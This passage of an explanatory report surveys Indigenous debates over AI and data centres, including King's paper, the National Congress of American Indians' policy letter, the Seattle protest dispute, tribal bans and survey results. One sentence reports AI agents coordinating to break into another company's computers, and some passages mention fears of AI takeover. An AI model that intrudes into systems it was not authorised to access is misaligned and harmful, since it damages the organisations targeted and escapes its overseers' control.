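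King puts the national total at 163.7 billion gallons a year. About 90 centres using 5 million gallons a day would account for all of that, so very few can use that much. The average across 5,426 centres is about 83,000 gallons a day. There is still a serious local objection, because a centre that took 5 million gallons a day from a dry valley could do a lot of harm there, even though it would barely affect the national total.

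### King's denial that AI is intelligent

King writes that AI "is not intelligent, it is not learning, and it definitely is not conscious", and calls it a cheap machine for sorting things into categories that doesn't work as advertised. Nobody has shown that AI systems are conscious, but a system can do something well, or do harm, without being conscious. Whether they "learn" depends partly on what the word means, but engineers use it when a program's performance improves as it processes examples, which does happen.

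The claim that AI generally doesn't function in the real world was wrong when King made it. Te Hiku Media's software already transcribed more than 90% of Māori words correctly. Two months after the paper came out, OpenAI's agents coordinated over several days to break into another company's computers, which a machine that could only sort things could not have done. The human labour behind AI doesn't explain the break-in either. People had labelled data and written the text the models learned from, but no hidden workers were typing the commands.

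The paper is not consistent on this point either. It also calls AI "simply a tool" that is dangerously powerful in the hands of the colonial West. Even a faulty tool can be dangerous, and police have arrested innocent people after facial recognition software made a false match. But King goes further and grants that AI may be capable of doing "wonderful things for humanity", and says it won't do them because companies built it for profit. This is a much better argument than the denial and doesn't depend on it, because who owns AI matters more if AI works well.

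Because King denies that AI works, King does not predict that it will take over the world. King predicts environmental collapse, caused by people who keep building data centres, and tells readers that by supporting campaigns against AI they can "quite literally help to save humanity". King is as alarmed about the future as many people who fear AI takeover, but for nearly the opposite reason.

King cites *AI*, an essay on the Stanford Humanities Center's website that Hēmi Whaanga wrote for the Honolulu position paper. Whaanga discusses whether AI will be the new coloniser, a question Whaanga heard from another Māori scholar, Rangi Matamua, and thinks no single paper can answer. King answers yes and tells readers to stop using generative AI immediately, while Whaanga wants Indigenous people to help write the global rules for AI and shape what it becomes.

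### The National Congress of American Indians

Tribal governments founded the National Congress of American Indians in 1944, and it calls itself the oldest, largest and most representative organisation of its kind. In March 2025 the Trump administration invited comments, including from tribes, on the national AI plan it was drawing up. The National Congress of American Indians' *Response to Request for Information* (2025) made nine recommendations on matters such as data, consent, infrastructure, jobs and national defence, but none is about humans losing control of AI.

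The strongest demands concern data. The congress wants the government to ban companies and agencies from scraping tribal data for AI without consent, with civil and criminal penalties. It calls the practice an "abomination" that tribes would treat as theft. These demands build on resolutions its members passed in 2022 and 2024, which say tribes may refuse or withdraw consent and have their data removed.

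In the letter, the congress also calls investment in AI infrastructure on tribal land a "transformative opportunity" to bring jobs and internet connections. One in three Native Americans lacks reliable internet access. The congress adds that developers must choose sites for data centres responsibly because the centres can use too much water. Its partner, the American Indian Policy Institute at Arizona State University, also thinks AI could strengthen tribal sovereignty if tribes govern it actively.

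In places, the congress adopts the administration's aims, such as American dominance in AI, and proposes "fast-track consultation channels" for AI projects. This may be good tactics, and the congress complains in its letter, with some reason, that slow federal consultation leads to bad projects and lawsuits. But Kyle Whyte's work on emergencies suggests that a faster process, while giving tribes an earlier say, may leave them less time to find out what they are agreeing to.

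### A dispute in Seattle

*For all its promise, AI is a potential threat to culture* (2025) reports that the congress's annual convention in Seattle in November 2025 included a session on AI and sovereignty called "Tending the Digital Fire", while protesters demonstrated against data centres with the slogan "You can't drink data". One speaker, Governor Stephen Roe Lewis of the Gila River Indian Community in Arizona, talked about protecting sovereignty in dealings over data centres and said, "We have to remain rooted in our culture and traditions."

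Two of the groups that protested, Honor the Earth and the Indigenous Environmental Network, issued a joint statement afterwards. They accused the congress of promoting generative AI to tribal leaders without explaining the risks, and pointed out that Google was among the convention's sponsors. They said their campaign had persuaded delegates to postpone a resolution supporting generative AI. They also demanded that the congress stop promoting the technology for three years, and stop describing data centres as a form of "digital sovereignty".

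This account comes from the protesters, who say the congress's leaders had not answered their emails. In the dispute over wording, the congress uses "sovereignty" to mean a tribe's right to decide about AI, including the right to say yes. The protesters think a tribe that hosts a data centre may profit while harming its neighbours and the land. Both could be true, because a tribe can act within its rights and still harm the tribe downstream.

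The National Congress of American Indians does not seem to have settled the matter in 2026, though it is unclear whether delegates have voted on the AI resolution since Seattle. Its *2026 Executive Council Winter Session Wrap-Up Report* (2026) lists four emergency resolutions, on immigration enforcement, tribal identity cards, Alaska Native representation and public land in Minnesota. In October the annual convention in Palm Springs passed a resolution on press freedom, according to Native News Online's *National Congress of American Indians Passes Press Freedom Resolution* (2026).

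The Affiliated Tribes of Northwest Indians, which has 57 member governments, held a panel on AI and data centres in September 2026 (Bartoo-Smith, *Tribal leaders talk AI, proposed legislation and national priorities*, 2026). Its speakers included Michael Running Wolf and Leonard Forsman of the Suquamish Tribe. A United South and Eastern Tribes (USET) presentation, *Tribal Concerns Regarding U.S. Data Center Expansion* (2026), lists water use, damage to sacred sites and poor consultation among the main worries, and notes that few jobs remain once construction ends.

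### The Cherokee Nation's ban

Tribal governments have been more decisive about data centres than about AI itself. The Cherokee Nation, the largest tribe in the United States, banned hyperscale data centres from some of its land in August 2026. Its principal chief, Chuck Hoskin Jr., had set up a task force in February to study them. He said then that refusing to study the matter would leave the nation "permanently on the sideline", according to Anadisgoi's *Cherokee Nation establishes task force to study the impact of data centers*.

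The Cherokee Nation's *Report on the Impact of Data Centers* (2026) describes a hyperscale data centre as one that covers more than 10,000 square feet and needs over 100 megawatts, roughly the average demand of 80,000 American homes. Google has for years run one at Pryor, inside the Cherokee reservation, and developers are working on two more. The Nation's task force could not say how many others developers were planning. No state or federal rule requires developers to register, and they often negotiate with towns under non-disclosure agreements, so residents may not hear of a project until it is well advanced.

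According to Anadisgoi's *Cherokee Nation issues data center task force report*, the ban covers land the tribe owns and land the federal government holds in trust. Elsewhere on the reservation, the tribe will not consider supporting a hyperscale data centre unless the developer consults it thoroughly about cultural and natural resources and involves the community throughout the project. The task force also recommended an advisory committee to assess future proposals.

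The ban is weaker than it sounds. Much of the land inside the reservation belongs to non-members, and the Supreme Court's 1981 ruling against the Crow left tribes little power over what non-members do on such land. A developer who buys a private field can therefore still build without the tribe's support. Tribal Business News reports that several large projects in Oklahoma have gone through town governments without formal tribal consultation. Many need no federal permit, which is often what would oblige officials to consult the tribe.

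The Cherokee Nation objects to a kind of building in particular places, but wants to keep using AI on its own terms. Its earlier *Task Force Report on AI, Data Sovereignty, Cybersecurity* called the technology a "generational opportunity" that brings generational challenges.

### Other tribes, for and against

The Northern Cheyenne in Montana went further. On 6 October 2026, their council voted unanimously to prohibit all data centres on tribal land, including projects already under way (*Data center developments banned by Northern Cheyenne Tribal Council*, Buffalo's Fire, 2026). In its resolution, the council called data centres contrary to the tribe's health, welfare and "sovereign interests". It cited pressure on water supplies and the risk of higher utility bills. The resolution also lists alternative names, such as "server farms" and "cloud campuses", so that developers can't avoid the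 ban by relabelling a project.

In March 2026 the council of the Seminole Nation of Oklahoma voted 24 to 0 for a moratorium on hyperscale data centres and, unusually, on generative AI itself, according to Buffalo's Fire's *Seminole Nation bans data center development on tribal lands* (2026). A start-up had asked the tribe to sign a non-disclosure agreement and a letter of intent. Because the tribe's government answers to its citizens, it had good reason to be suspicious of a request for secrecy before any public debate.

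Other tribes have objected to data centres in particular places. The Hualapai in Arizona passed a resolution against building them on their reservation, partly because of water shortages on the Colorado River (KNAU's *Hualapai Tribe passes resolution opposing data center construction on the reservation* (2026)). The Saint Regis Mohawk Tribal Council opposes them on or near its territory in New York (Rickert's *Saint Regis Mohawk Tribe Opposes Hyperscale Data Center Development Near Akwesasne* (2026)). Further west in New York, the Tonawanda Seneca Nation has sued over a data centre next to its land.

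Indigenous governments have no single view of data centres, and some tribes see them as a business opportunity. At a U.S. Department of Energy webinar for tribes, Colusa Indian Energy described building power projects in partnership with data centres, and another speaker described running a successful tribally owned data centre. *Data Centers in Indian Country* (2026), on the legal blog Turtle Talk, describes some tribes rejecting the centres, some embracing them, and others pausing to study the matter. In *The Data Center Debate Taking Over Native American Tribes* (2026), the Lakota-Dakota journalist Petala Ironcloud found Native candidates for office similarly divided before the 2026 elections.

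### The United Nations

The United Nations chose "Indigenous Peoples and AI: Defending Rights, Shaping Futures" as the theme of its International Day of the World's Indigenous Peoples in August 2025. The theme combines the concerns of the protesters in Seattle with the hopes of the congress they were protesting against, but it does not commit any government to act.

In July 2026 Indigenous leaders warned the UN that the rapid growth of AI data centres threatened their rights, as Gabay (2026) reported in *Data centers are booming. Indigenous leaders want help protecting their lands*. Their concerns included pressure on water and inadequate consultation. Gabay also reports that some communities welcome such projects for the money, and that an Indigenous-led data centre is planned in Alberta. The leaders' warnings were not findings by a UN body, and they were about the effects of building AI,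 not about AI systems taking control.

### Survey evidence

The Cherokee task force's survey is the best available evidence of what ordinary citizens of one tribe think. Of the 1,593 people who responded through the tribe's online citizen portal, 64% opposed building hyperscale data centres within the reservation, 14% were in favour and 22% were unsure. The survey has serious limits, because about one in 300 of the Cherokee Nation's more than 475,000 citizens took part, and people with strong opinions were probably more likely to do so.

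The majority is so large that most Cherokee citizens probably don't like the idea, but the exact percentages mean little. The survey also asked about construction in one place, so it doesn't measure views on AI in general. Someone could oppose a data centre near Claremore because of the noise and use a chatbot every day, or welcome the jobs and still fear that AI will destroy humanity.

There is no known representative survey of Indigenous people's views on extinction from AI, in the United States or any other country. National polls seldom include enough Indigenous respondents to report their answers separately. It is therefore unknown whether Sangma's fear or King's disbelief is more common among Indigenous people, and neither of them claims to have measured this.

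### Where the two concerns meet

Sangma's article and King's paper both cover surveillance, stolen culture and violence against women, but only Sangma's article also covers extinction by AI. This difference comes mainly from what each author thinks AI can do. Someone who becomes convinced that AI works could keep all of King's objections to how companies build it and also start to worry about takeover.

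The two concerns can also lead to the same demand. Honor the Earth wants a three-year halt to the promotion of large data centres on Native land, and many people who fear AI takeover want to slow the growth of computing power. They could campaign together against a particular project, but the alliance might end if the developer recycled its cooling water, paid for its own power lines and obtained the tribe's consent. Those steps would meet most of the objections that tribal councils have raised. People worried about takeover would still oppose the project, because the models trained there would be just as capable.

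A company might convince every safety researcher that its AI was under control and still take a tribe's water without asking. An international agreement to limit AI could make this worse if it allowed a few approved data centres and governments put them where people nearby had the least power to refuse.

If applied to AI, the right to refuse contact that the Indigenous studies scholars propose would need a body that can refuse on behalf of a whole people. The tribal votes show that such bodies exist. The Northern Cheyenne council is one, and it used that power after long internal turmoil, reviving a proposal that had stalled in 2025 when the previous council lost office. But the council could refuse only the buildings, so Northern Cheyenne citizens will still have to live with whatever systems companies train elsewhere.
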